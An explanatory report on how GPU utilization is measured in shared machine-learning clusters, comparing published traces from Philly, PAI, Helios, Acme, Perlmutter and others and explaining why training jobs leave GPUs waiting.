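# Idle and underused GPUs in shared machine learning clusters

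## What counts as an idle GPU, and how is it measured?

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Most AI models now train and run on GPUs. Because GPUs are expensive, companies and universities often buy them in bulk, connect the servers that hold them with a fast network, and let many teams use them as a shared cluster. Several operators have published logs from their clusters, which show many GPUs sitting unused, or doing far less than they could, while other work waits in a queue.

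Figures for how well clusters use their GPUs range from under 10% to over 95%, and much of that spread comes from people using "utilization" to mean different quantities. A GPU can also be idle without being wasted, for example when an operator keeps it free for a surge in traffic. A GPU that spends a week on a misconfigured run is wasted even though it is never idle. An idle GPU may also be monitored, since an operator can know that it is idle and leave it that way.

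### How a job gets its GPUs and gives them back

Microsoft's Philly, a service for training models, is a well-documented example of such a pool. In *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019) described how it worked and studied 96,260 jobs that ran on it over 75 days in late 2017. To start a job, a user submitted the training code, packaged with the software it needed, and specified the number of GPUs. The job then joined the queue for the user's group, and each group had a GPU quota. The scheduler, the software that assigned GPUs to jobs, respected the quotas but lent spare GPUs to any group that needed more than its share. It could stop jobs to restore the balance, but did so only once 90% of all the GPUs were in use.

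A job that needs several GPUs needs them all at once, because they work on parts of the same training step and then exchange results. Philly's scheduler therefore collects GPUs as they become free, looking first for sets on one server or within one fast section of the network. It holds them for two or three minutes. If the set is still incomplete, it releases them all, waits two minutes and tries again. After enough failures, it accepts GPUs that are further apart.

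Once the job starts, it has exclusive use of its GPUs until it finishes, fails or its owner stops it. The reason, according to Jeon and colleagues, is that a GPU slowed by a second job would hold up all the others working on the same model. This also means nobody else can use a GPU while its job leaves it idle, and some Philly jobs ran for weeks. Operators can now split certain GPUs into as many as seven isolated parts, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *Profiling*. But in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) describe a university cluster of 756 GPUs that still assigned only whole GPUs when they observed it for 31 days in February and March 2026.

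### Four states of a GPU

"Idle" covers several conditions, because a job can hold a GPU without using it. A GPU may be unassigned, with no job holding it. It may be assigned but have no program loaded, as when a job starts by downloading a large model. It may have a program and its data in memory but compute nothing, for example because the next batch of training data has not arrived from storage. Or it may be computing with only part of the chip.

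Lei and colleagues classified GPUs using readings taken every second. They call a GPU with no program loaded *deep idle*, whether or not a job has reserved it. The hardware looks the same in both cases, so only the scheduler's records show whether the GPU is reserved. A GPU with a program loaded is *execution-idle* when every available reading of its computing and memory activity stays below 5%, and its traffic with other devices below 1 gigabyte a second, for at least five seconds in a row. In one job on an NVIDIA L40S, the GPU drew about 110 watts while the program was loaded and waiting, and about 35 watts after it ended.

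In jobs of two hours or more, 24% of the GPU time that the jobs held was deep idle, 15% was execution-idle, and the remaining 61% was active. A GPU counts as active even if its highest reading is only 6%, so the active share does not separate partial use from full use.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the allocation ratio, the share of a cluster's GPUs that are assigned to jobs. It can be calculated from the scheduler's records alone, but it only detects GPUs that are unassigned, not those that are assigned but underused. On the Philly cluster, jobs held most of the GPUs, yet the GPUs in use averaged only about 52% utilization. Jeon and colleagues called the allocation figure misleading on its own.

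NVIDIA's standard command-line tool prints a number called GPU utilization. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of a short sampling period, between a sixth of a second and one second, during which at least one kernel (a routine that runs on the GPU) was executing. The percentage does not depend on how much of the chip the kernel occupies. An NVIDIA A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the computing, and *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) points out that a job using only one of them can still register as 100% utilization. The same study demonstrates this gap with a kernel that only loops for 20 seconds, run on varying numbers of SMs.

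Nor does the kernel have to be getting anywhere. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026), a field report on training across several servers, describes a deadlock in which the GPUs waited on one another for ever. Utilization stayed at 100% and the training throughput was zero. The engineers learned to read electrical power instead, which falls when the chip waits:

| Power per GPU | GPU utilization | What the GPUs were doing |
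|---|---|---|
| about 940–1,040 W | 100% on all | computing |
| about 640 W | 100% on all | exchanging results with one another |
| about 575 W | 55–100%, uneven | waiting for training data |
| about 190–195 W | 0% on one, 100% on the rest | hanging, or waiting on storage |
| about 135 W | 0% on all | nothing |

GPU utilization is therefore an upper bound on real use. A low reading is good evidence that a GPU is computing little, but a GPU with a high reading could be doing almost any amount of computation.

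SM utilization gives a tighter bound because it measures each computing unit (SM) separately. NVIDIA's version, called SM activity, is the fraction of time that an SM had at least one group of threads in progress, averaged over all SMs. The A100 job on one SM scores just under 1% on this measure. NVIDIA's guidance says that effective use requires 80% or more, though 80% does not guarantee it, and that a reading under 50% probably indicates ineffective use. The measure's main weakness is that it counts threads as active while they wait for data from memory.

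Papers also use the term "SM utilization" differently. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) uses it for the number of SMs a kernel needs, which describes the program more than how busy the GPU was over a given period. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes its SM reading as the time in which threads were active on *any* SM, which, taken literally, is close to ordinary GPU utilization. The same study reports a mean GPU utilization of 71.77% across 118,276 jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer, but this figure averages each job's peak, so a job that reached 100% for ten seconds and then sat idle for an hour would count as 100%.

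Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, starts from the work and leaves the chip's activity counters aside. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up a neural network's arithmetic. Anyone who knows the model's design can estimate how many of them each token (a word or piece of a word) requires. The rest is a comparison with the chip's theoretical peak, which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) writes as:

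MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs required per token) ÷ peak FLOPs per second

Google researchers popularized MFU in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM, and *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) sets out their calculation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, to the forward pass through the model, and about four to the backward pass, which computes the corrections. A further term, which grows with the length of the text, covers the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. Without that term, a model with 10 billion parameters needs roughly 60 billion operations per token. An NVIDIA H100 has a rated peak of 989 trillion operations a second, so one that trains this model at 1,650 tokens a second has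 an MFU of 10%.

No training job reaches 100% model FLOPs utilization (MFU), because the GPU's rated peak is theoretical. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports that its H100s averaged 558 trillion operations a second, which is 56% of the rated peak but 70% of the 794.5 trillion that practitioners regard as attainable. MFU also leaves out operations that the GPU performed but the model did not strictly need. For example, engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) found that counting this repeated work raised the figure for one job on 256 GPUs from 26% to 33%.

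Average utilization also depends on which hours are counted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady running during the main phase of training, and 18% when the slow steps after restarts are included. Both figures cover steps that the GPUs executed. They exclude time spent waiting for the next batch of data, which also slows training.

### From 90 GPUs to 23

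In a hypothetical cluster of 100 GPUs, jobs hold 90, and those 90 average 52% GPU utilization, a figure taken from Philly. The cluster's allocation ratio is 90%, but it delivers about 47 GPUs' worth of busy time (90 × 0.52 = 46.8).

If the kernels also occupy an average of half the SMs while they run, the occupied SMs are equivalent to those of 46.8 × 0.5 = 23.4 GPUs.

The one-half figure has to be measured only while the GPUs are busy. NVIDIA's SM activity metric already averages over time as well as over the chip's units, so a kernel that fills the whole chip for a fifth of the time and one that fills a fifth of the chip the whole time both give a reading of 20%. For the 90 assigned GPUs, the reading would be 26%. Multiplying that by the 52% of time the GPUs were busy would count the quiet periods twice. The correct calculation is 90 × 0.26, which again gives 23.4.

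Calculating MFU requires one more invented number. If the occupied units perform the model's arithmetic at 40% of their rated speed, the cluster does as much of that arithmetic as 9.4 GPUs would at their theoretical peak, so its MFU, averaged over all 100 GPUs and all hours, is about 9%.

### The "below 10%" remark

A number of that size drew attention in 2026. In June, the podcast Latent Space published *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, an interview with Anjney Midha, founder of the computing company AMP. The hosts write in their introduction that a frontier lab like xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "could be running at sub-10% MFU". Midha gives no figure for xAI in his answer on utilization, but he distinguishes MFU from the share of cards in use. He regards 96% of cards in use as standard and recalls that Google treated 95% as an outage. He puts the best MFU in the industry at 60 to 70%.

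The better-documented number is slightly higher. In the spring of 2026, The Information reported that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. It also reported that xAI had around 500,000 GPUs. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* had already quoted a memo in which xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, called training performance "embarrassingly low", but the article gave no MFU, so the 11% figure rests on one unnamed source.

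Retellings treated the figure as a count of GPUs in use. The headline of Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* would suggest to a reader that some 490,000 GPUs were idle. Huxiu's *都在说缺算力，90%的AI芯片却被“浪费”了？* (2026), a Chinese article whose title asks whether 90% of AI chips are "wasted" amid talk of a shortage, attributed the podcast's sentence to Midha but replaced "MFU" with "GPU utilization". The article later defines MFU correctly, but then claims that at 10% a $500 million cluster yields $50 million of computing while the other $450 million sits idle. By that reasoning, even the best-run clusters Midha knows of would leave 30 to 40% of their chips idle.

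A GPU can be fully occupied and still do little arithmetic, so 10% MFU does not mean that it is 90% idle. When a task requires a lot of data for each calculation, the computing units have to wait for data from memory, and GPU utilization can stay high while MFU drops, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* notes. Large training runs lose more time while GPUs exchange results, yet GPU utilization can stay at 100% throughout, as the B300 readings show. Beam's GPUs were training a model at 21% MFU. Latent Space gives the same figure for GPT-3 and about 46% for PaLM.

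Even so, 11% is low. A researcher at a rival firm told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggle to pass 40%, but still called 11% appallingly low. At 11%, xAI would get a little over a quarter as much useful arithmetic from each GPU as a rival at 40%. Some of the shortfall may be idle time. The Information's explanation is that training comes in bursts, with quieter periods while researchers study the results. Those periods lower an MFU averaged over every hour, but not one calculated only over training steps, as Beam's is.

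An MFU figure puts a loose upper limit on idle time. Suppose a 10% figure covers every GPU and every hour, and no job runs at more than 65% of peak, the middle of Midha's range. The GPUs must then have been computing for at least 10/65 of the time, or about 15%, so they could have been idle for anywhere from 0% to about 85% of it. Only the allocation ratio and the GPU utilization for the same weeks would narrow that range.

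## How busy are the GPUs in shared training clusters?

### Philly in 2017

Jeon and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic study of a shared cluster for training models. For their study, they combined the Philly scheduler's log, the text each job printed as it ran, and the GPU activity that a monitoring program recorded on every server once a minute. Fourteen groups shared the cluster, which had thousands of GPUs, all of the same type, in servers that held two or eight each.

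GPU utilization, which is an upper bound on real use, averaged 52.32% across the GPUs that jobs held. It varied with the size of the job and with how the job ended:

| GPUs in the job | Finished normally | Killed by the user | Failed | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.51% | 37.02% | 62.82% | 52.38% |
| 4 | 51.13% | 34.39% | 50.95% | 45.18% |
| 8 | 51.09% | 60.63% | 64.34% | 58.99% |
| 16 | 44.88% | 36.98% | 39.02% | 40.39% |
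| All sizes | 52.43% | 42.98% | 60.43% | 52.32% |

Among jobs that finished normally, utilization hardly differed between one, four and eight GPUs and dropped only at 16. Eight GPUs fit in one of Philly's larger servers, where they exchange results over internal links. A 16-GPU job has to exchange results over the network between servers, and its GPUs may be idle until the exchange ends.

To isolate this effect, Jeon and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition model, on two GPUs and varied only where the GPUs were and what ran beside them. Utilization was 57.7% with both GPUs in one server and 49.6% with one GPU in each of two servers. It fell to 37.5% when each of the two servers also ran another job that competed for the internal links, and to 36.5% when the neighbouring jobs also used the network.

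Training speed fell 35%, from 114.8 images a second with the best placement to 74.1 with the worst. Utilization fell 37%, so it tracked training speed closely in this test. Even with the best placement, the GPUs were idle 42% of the time. Doubling the number of images in each training step from 32 to 64 raised utilization to 71.1%, and larger steps added little more.

The cluster's ordinary jobs follow the same order, though they trained many different models, so placement need not explain the whole difference. Eight-GPU jobs on a single server averaged 56.9%. Sixteen-GPU jobs averaged 43.7% on two servers, 40.9% across four and about 28% across eight, where they had other jobs as neighbours. (For the two-server jobs, the paper's text gives 34.3% and its table 43.7%. The medians fit the table.)

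GPUs were sometimes busy with jobs that produced no usable model. On Philly, users killed 13.5% of jobs and another 17.2% failed, and together these jobs took about 55% of all GPU time. The failed jobs kept their GPUs busier than the successful ones did, at 60% compared with 52%.

How much of that 55% was waste depends on why each job stopped. Killed jobs account for 37.7 points of it, and a user who stops a run because the model is learning badly has still learned something from the run. A crash after a day of training is closer to pure loss. One type of communication failure between servers made up about 1% of failures on Philly, but the median job that hit it had already run for 23 hours, and these failures used 15% of the GPU time spent on failed attempts. Syntax errors were more than twice as common but used 0.3% of that time, because half of them stopped the job within 35 seconds.

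Some successful jobs may also have run longer than necessary. Jeon and colleagues could track the training loss, a measure of the model's error, in about 2,500 jobs. Around three quarters of those that finished came within 0.1% of their lowest loss after 40% of their passes through the data. On average, finished jobs spent 62% of their GPU time lowering the loss by the last 0.1%. Whether that time was wasted depends on how much the 0.1% mattered to the user, which utilization counters can't measure.

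### Four later clusters

GPU use was much lower on PAI, Alibaba's cloud platform for machine learning. *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) analysed PAI's work on 6,742 GPUs in July and August 2020. More than 1,300 users submitted 1.2 million tasks, a mixture of training and inference (running a trained model to answer requests). PAI split each task into one or more instances, or separate copies of a program, and each instance could request part of a GPU. The median request was for half a GPU, but the median use was 0.042 of a GPU. About 18% of instances barely used a GPU because they mainly fetched or prepared data on the server's ordinary processors.

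Several programs could run on the same GPU, so the 0.042 figure for a typical program is a weaker guide to how busy a typical GPU was. In a simulation, Weng and colleagues found that sharing halved the number of GPUs the cluster needed on average. Even with sharing, only 7% of GPU utilization readings were 95% or higher. Some machines were still very busy. When the eight-GPU machines were ranked by GPU utilization at each moment, the one at the 90th percentile averaged 82%.

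The Chinese AI company SenseTime appears to have done far better. In *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied Helios, SenseTime's data centre for developing models. Their records cover four clusters with 6,416 GPUs from April to September 2020. Of the 3.36 million jobs recorded, 1.58 million used GPUs. "Cluster utilization" ranged from 65% to 90% depending on the hour of the day. It dropped only slightly at night, because training jobs run unattended for hours or days.

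Hu and colleagues define cluster utilization as the share of GPUs that are active. Because they calculate it from job logs, a GPU counts as active as soon as it is allocated to a job. The figure therefore measures the share of GPUs allocated, not how heavily they are used. It does not show that Helios used its GPUs more fully than Philly.

Failed jobs took up 9.3% of GPU time in Helios, about half the 17.8% share in Philly. The Philly figure comes from Jeon and colleagues' own table. Hu and colleagues put it at over a third, but the table gives that share to jobs that users killed.

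The MIT SuperCloud is a smaller research machine with 448 NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Its users include beginners who write and test their programs on it. Li, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Enabling Workloads on Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System*, examined 47,120 GPU jobs from a 125-day period, all lasting at least 30 seconds. The median job's average SM utilization was 16%, and only a fifth of jobs averaged more than 50%. These readings came from NVIDIA's standard command-line tool, so they are probably ordinary GPU utilization rather than SM utilization, a stricter measure that would be lower still.

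Queues there were short despite the low use. Seventy per cent of GPU jobs waited less than a minute, because the operators had bought enough GPUs to meet demand and let several jobs share a server's CPUs. On the Princeton University cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, average SM activity across all 319 GPUs was also low, at 29% over ten days in autumn 2024, but jobs that needed several GPUs waited a median of two days. Low use on the Princeton cluster was therefore far more likely to delay someone else's work.

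Of these, Shanghai AI Laboratory's data centre, Acme, best reflects how developers build large language models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers two of its clusters, Seren and Kalos, from March to August 2023. Together they had 4,704 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The laboratory used both clusters only to develop language models, which had between 7 billion and more than 123 billion parameters, and ran its finished models for users on a separate cluster.

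Median GPU utilization was 97% in Seren and 99% in Kalos. Readings were concentrated at 0% and 100%, whereas those in Philly and PAI were spread broadly in between. The study attributes this pattern mainly to the models, nearly all of which had the same basic design and used the GPU heavily.

Utilization at Acme was high, but much of the work was unfinished. About 40% of jobs failed, and completed jobs used only 20–30% of the GPU resources. Not all the work in unfinished jobs was lost, since a long training run saves copies of the model as it goes, and engineers can restart from the latest copy after a crash.

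### Uneven use inside one job

All of these figures are averages over a job's GPUs and its running time. Data from Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the US research centre NERSC, show how much variation this averaging can hide. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) analysed 75,703 jobs from March 2025, using readings taken from every GPU every ten seconds. Perlmutter has 1,792 servers with four A100s each. Much of its work is scientific computing, and 44% of the jobs did their arithmetic only in a high-precision format that AI models seldom need.

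The study measures how unevenly a job uses its GPUs within each minute:

spatial imbalance = 1 − (sum of the GPUs' utilization) ÷ (number of GPUs × utilization of the busiest GPU)

One measure compares a job's GPUs with each other in each minute. It is 0 if four GPUs all run at 80%, and 1 − 80/320, or 0.75, if one runs at 80% and the other three at 0%. The job's score is the average over all its minutes. A second measure compares each GPU with itself over time. It is 1 minus the ratio of the GPU's average utilization to its peak, and the job's score is that of its least steady GPU.

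Jobs with high average utilization mostly used their GPUs evenly, both across GPUs and over time. Among jobs averaging over 70%, 97% scored below 0.30 for imbalance between GPUs, and 89% scored below 0.30 for imbalance over time. Among jobs averaging under 30%, only 34% scored below 0.30 for imbalance between GPUs, and two thirds scored above 0.70 for imbalance over time. A low average on Perlmutter therefore usually came from bursts of activity separated by long gaps, often on only some of the job's GPUs.

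In 12% of the four-GPU jobs on Perlmutter, three of the GPUs stayed idle throughout. The scheduler allocates whole servers, so a user who asks for one GPU receives four. The idle GPUs result from this rule and don't necessarily mean that the user made a careless request. Li and colleagues similarly found that about 40% of multi-GPU jobs on the SuperCloud left at least half of their GPUs idle.

Sencan and colleagues analysed Perlmutter's data for July 2024 and reported instead that most jobs used their GPUs evenly over time. The two studies calculate steadiness differently, which could account for the disagreement. Sencan and colleagues combine three measures of fluctuation and rescale each one so that the most extreme job scores 1, which means a few very erratic jobs can push the other jobs' scores towards zero. Cankur and colleagues score each GPU against its own peak, so other jobs don't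 affect the result.

Cankur and colleagues also removed every job that averaged below 1% utilization. The July 2024 data indicate how much this exclusion matters, since 14% of jobs never rose above 0% but took only 3% of the machine's time. Similarly, about 18% of jobs in the Princeton data were fully idle, and they took 2.8% of reserved GPU time. On both machines, completely idle jobs were common but mostly short or small, and far more capacity went unused in jobs that did some work.

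### Which figures can be compared

The table below compares the clusters. Philly's size comes from the comparison in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*.

| Cluster and period | GPUs | Work | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly, Oct–Dec 2017 | 2,490 | Training; 96,260 jobs | Mean GPU utilization of GPUs in use | 52% |
| PAI, Jul–Aug 2020 | 6,742 | Training and inference; 1.2 million tasks | GPU use of the median instance | 0.042 of a GPU |
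| Helios, Apr–Sep 2020 | 6,416 | Mostly training; 1.58 million GPU jobs | Allocation ratio | 65–90% |
| MIT SuperCloud, 125 days (2022 paper) | 448 | Research and prototyping; 47,120 GPU jobs | Median of job averages, probably GPU utilization | 16% |
| Acme, Mar–Aug 2023 | 4,704 | Language-model development; about 684,000 GPU jobs | Median GPU utilization | 97% and 99% |
| Perlmutter, July 2024 | 6,144 | Science and AI; 118,276 jobs | Mean of job peaks, GPU utilization | 72% |
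| Princeton, 10 days in autumn 2024 | 319 | University research; 7,399 jobs | Mean SM activity | 29% |
| Perlmutter, March 2025 | 7,168 | Science and AI; 75,703 jobs | Median of job averages, GPU utilization | 38% for jobs on one server, about 20% above 512 GPUs |

The figures in the results column cannot be used to rank the clusters. The Acme study comes closest to a fair comparison, with median GPU utilization of 99% for Kalos, 97% for Seren, 48% for Philly and 4% for PAI. The gap between the two Acme clusters and Philly is too large to be explained by differences in method. PAI's position is less certain because its 4% matches Weng and colleagues' figure for the median instance, so it may describe small programs that shared a GPU.

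The SuperCloud's 16% and Perlmutter's 38% are both medians of per-job averages, but the studies excluded different jobs. About 30% of the SuperCloud's jobs had close to zero SM utilization. Excluding them would move the median to what is now the 65th percentile and narrow the gap with Perlmutter.

The Helios figure is an allocation ratio, so it is best compared with PAI's two allocation ratios. Jobs on PAI held over 70% of the GPUs in machines with cheaper cards and 49% of those in machines with the most powerful cards. Princeton's 29% looks low beside the other figures in the table because it is the only one that clearly comes from the stricter SM measure. Perlmutter's 72% for July 2024 is an average of peaks, so the difference from the March 2025 figure doesn't show that use declined.

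### Averages and the two groups of jobs

A cluster's average GPU utilization doesn't show whether idle time is spread across all the GPUs or concentrated in some of them. If the average is 50%, every GPU might be busy half the time, in which case the operator could try running two jobs on each one. But it's also possible that half the GPUs run constantly while the other half do nothing. Then the operator would gain nothing by doubling up jobs on the busy GPUs, and needs to find the idle ones and reassign them.

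Most real clusters are a mixture, but several show signs of a split between busy and mostly idle jobs. On Philly, eight-GPU jobs on one server had a median utilization of 73% but a mean of 57%, which implies a group of very low readings. On the SuperCloud, Li and colleagues recorded 2,149 jobs in detail and found that the median job was active for 84% of its running time, while a quarter of jobs were active for 14% or less. The type of work explains part of this split. Jobs that ran to a normal end had a median SM utilization of 21%, compared with zero for jobs in which users were still debugging a program or typing commands interactively.

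The split is clear in Acme's readings, where a median can mislead as much as a mean. A median of 99% requires only that half the readings be 99% or higher. If all the others were zero, the mean would be about 50%, close to Philly's. The published median is therefore consistent with a good deal of idle time, although it establishes that Acme's GPUs were usually at or near full utilization when they had work.

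Average utilization also depends on whether it is calculated per job or per GPU hour. In Kalos, the runs that trained models from scratch made up 3.2% of jobs and 94% of GPU time, while tests of the resulting models made up 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time. If, hypothetically, the large training runs kept their GPUs 99% busy and all other jobs kept theirs 50% busy, the average would be about 96% per GPU hour but only about 52% per job, and the per-job figure alone would make Kalos look similar to Philly.

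Other clusters are skewed in the same way, though less extremely. In Helios, more than half of GPU jobs used a single GPU, but these jobs took only 3–12% of GPU time. At Princeton, single-GPU jobs made up 95% of all jobs, and half of them averaged under 5% SM activity. This is little evidence of how busy the larger jobs kept their GPUs. To estimate how much hardware stands idle, an analyst has to weight each job by the GPU time it held. The studies of the SuperCloud, PAI and Perlmutter mostly give figures per job or per instance, which are better suited to describing what a typical user does.

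### Missing records from the largest training clusters

Acme is the only cluster in the table that existed solely to develop large language models, and it is small by current standards. Its 4,704 GPUs are about 1% of the 500,000 that The Information reported for xAI in 2026. Alibaba's 2025 trace covers 155,410 GPUs, but it comes from a cluster that runs many kinds of work. University data cannot substitute for industry data. Lei and colleagues caution that their own cluster does not represent industry clusters, many of which specialise in training or in serving models.

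One reason is that researchers use the traces to test the schedulers they design, which requires realistic queues of competing jobs. For years they relied on Philly's data, and Hu and colleagues released the Helios trace to give them an alternative. A trace from a cluster that spends months on one enormous job is of little use for such tests. Kalos was already close to being such a cluster, with jobs of at least 256 GPUs taking more than 96% of its GPU time.

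Comparable records for individual jobs are also hard to obtain from different sites because permissions and monitoring systems vary, Cankur and colleagues write. Commercial secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle at the leading AI companies, since a full trace would reveal how large their training runs are, how often those runs fail and when a new one starts.

When developers publish a utilization figure, it is usually the MFU of a single training run, like the one Google published for PaLM. That figure leaves out GPUs that were waiting for repair, held in reserve or between runs at the time.

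## Why do running jobs leave their GPUs waiting?

Published averages show how much GPU time goes unused, but seldom why. Part of the reason is that a training job repeats the same cycle, often many thousands of times, and even a short wait in each cycle adds up to days over a long run.

### One training step

In each training step, the server's ordinary processors (CPUs) read a batch of examples from storage, decode them (for instance, by unpacking compressed images), and prepare them for the model. The server then copies the batch into the GPU's memory over PCIe, the standard link between a GPU and the rest of the server. The GPU runs the model on the batch, works out how each parameter should change, and updates the model. If a job uses several GPUs, they combine their proposed changes before updating the model, so that they all continue with the same one. From time to time, the job also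 saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it can restart after a failure.

A well-written program overlaps these stages, so that the CPUs prepare the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. The slowest stage then determines how long each step takes, as Andersen, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*. Suppose that the CPUs take 0.3 seconds to prepare a batch and the GPU takes 0.2 seconds to process it. Without overlap, a step takes 0.5 seconds and the GPU is busy 40% of the time. With overlap, a step takes 0.3 seconds and the GPU is busy for two thirds of it. Adding a second CPU process in parallel would deliver a batch every 0.15 seconds, and the GPU would no longer wait.

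Andersen and colleagues timed 11 models on NVIDIA H100 GPUs to find out which stage is slowest in practice. Reading from storage took at most 7% of the time per batch. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, read less than 50 kibibytes a second and still kept its H100 busy, because text is compact and the model does a lot of arithmetic on it. Unpacking medical scans on the CPUs, however, took up to 83% of the time per batch. Training also stopped between steps, for up to 65 seconds at the end of an epoch (one full pass through the training data).

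These were mostly tests of one job on one GPU, reading from a fast disk in the same server. In a shared cluster, many servers may read from the same storage at once. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup on training a language model with 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, describes a storage bottleneck that appeared at about 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. In the same project, competition for access to the data once made training take more than eight hours to start.

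GPUs that exchange results have to wait for each other, because one that finishes early can't continue until the slowest has caught up. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* describes a job on Princeton's cluster that was probably training an AI model on 16 GPUs. The GPUs were idle for one second in every seven, presumably while they synchronized. The network links ran at full capacity for two seconds at a time. This pattern repeated for 12 hours, leaving GPUs idle for a total of about 27 GPU-hours (the study gives 21). Readings taken every ten seconds would have shown a slightly lower average instead of the individual pauses.

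Estimates of how much this waiting wastes vary. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) examined 350 training jobs and estimated that they wasted 24% of GPU resources, compared with a case in which every worker took the average time. In 83% of the jobs, some workers were slow to exchange data, and in 18% some were slow to prepare it. The GPUs' own computation caused none of the delay. Lablup cites a lower figure from Lin and colleagues' study of clusters that train language models, where slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of GPU hours, mainly because the program divided the work unevenly or paused to free memory. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026) notes that work can be uneven simply because training examples differ in size.

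A checkpoint can hold up the GPU for more or less time, depending on how the program saves it. A checkpoint contains the model and a running record of its past changes, so it can be several times the size of the model alone. With the synchronous method, the GPU waits until all of this is in storage. With the asynchronous method, it waits only until the data is in the server's main memory, and the program writes it to storage in the background. Andersen and colleagues saved Llama's 18-gibibyte checkpoint every 100 steps. Training ran at 70% of its normal speed with the synchronous method and 89% with the asynchronous one.

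GPUs also wait before training begins and after it breaks down. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) combines these losses in one formula:

effective training time = 1 − (time to start + number of failures × time to recover) ÷ total time

In Lablup's project, the median downtime after a failure was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted it. If each failure caused the median downtime, a ten-day run that took two hours to start and failed ten times would spend about 91% of its time training with automatic restarts and 85% with manual ones. These percentages include any training the run had to repeat.

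### Microsoft's diagnosis of 400 jobs

Timing a few models shows where a GPU can wait, but not which waits are common in real jobs. In *An Empirical Study on Low GPU Utilization of Deep Learning Jobs* (2024), Gao, He and colleagues studied jobs on an internal Microsoft platform where hundreds of developers trained and tested models. They collected the jobs from ten days in August 2021 and excluded any that had failed, were stopped by someone or were still running. From the rest, they randomly selected 400 jobs with an average GPU utilization of 50% or less.

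Two researchers diagnosed each job independently. They read its code, used the messages in its log to work out when each part had run, and compared those times with readings of GPU, CPU and memory use. If GPU utilization fell to zero while the log showed the job saving its model, for example, checkpointing was the likely cause. When a case remained unclear, they asked the developer. The two diagnoses rarely differed, with a score of 94.51% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In total they found 706 issues, or between one and two per job:

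| Cause | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slow copying from main memory to the GPU | 197 | 27.90% |
| Unsuitable batch size | 181 | 25.64% |
| Synchronous checkpoints | 116 | 16.43% |
| Data exchange between GPUs | 50 | 7.08% |
| Preparing data on CPUs | 28 | 3.97% |
| Too little GPU memory | 22 | 3.12% |
| Reading input from remote storage | 18 | 2.55% |
| Fetching data or models from outside websites | 18 | 2.55% |
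| Misused library functions | 16 | 2.27% |
| Interactive sessions | 15 | 2.12% |
| Uploading intermediate results | 14 | 1.98% |
| Installing software for ten minutes or more | 12 | 1.70% |
| Job not released after its work was done | 9 | 1.27% |
| More GPUs requested than used | 6 | 0.85% |
| Work that needed no GPU | 4 | 0.57% |

Data operations, which include copying, preparing, fetching, uploading and exchanging data, make up 46.03% of the issues. This is their share of diagnoses rather than of idle time, because each issue counts once regardless of how much time it wasted. One job spent 96 seconds of each 168-second epoch saving the model. A slow copy that took up 2% of another job's time would count the same in the table.

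Experiments with three fixes show how far apart frequency and cost can be. Gao and colleagues applied them to a job that trained BERT, a language model, on eight GPUs:

| Change to the BERT job | Average GPU utilization | Speed compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.21% | 1.00× |
| Faster copying to the GPU | 56.25% | 1.15× |
| Asynchronous checkpoints | 60.96% | 1.20× |
| Batch size raised from 32 to 768 | 59.06% | 4.92× |
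| All three | 85.78% | 7.52× |

Slow copying was the most common issue, yet fixing it made the job only 15% faster. It usually came from a default setting in PyTorch, the software in which many developers write their models, and took a change of one setting to correct. (The real BERT job already had the faster setting. The researchers switched it off for the comparison, so the total gain over the job as its developer ran it would be closer to 6.5 times.)

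Raising the batch size, the number of examples in each step, made the job almost five times faster but barely changed its average utilization. Larger batches used more of the chip at once, so the GPUs were busy for only about a fifth as long in total. The job's other stages took as long as before, so they filled a larger share of a much shorter run. Most of the waste in this job was in the time that the counter recorded as busy.

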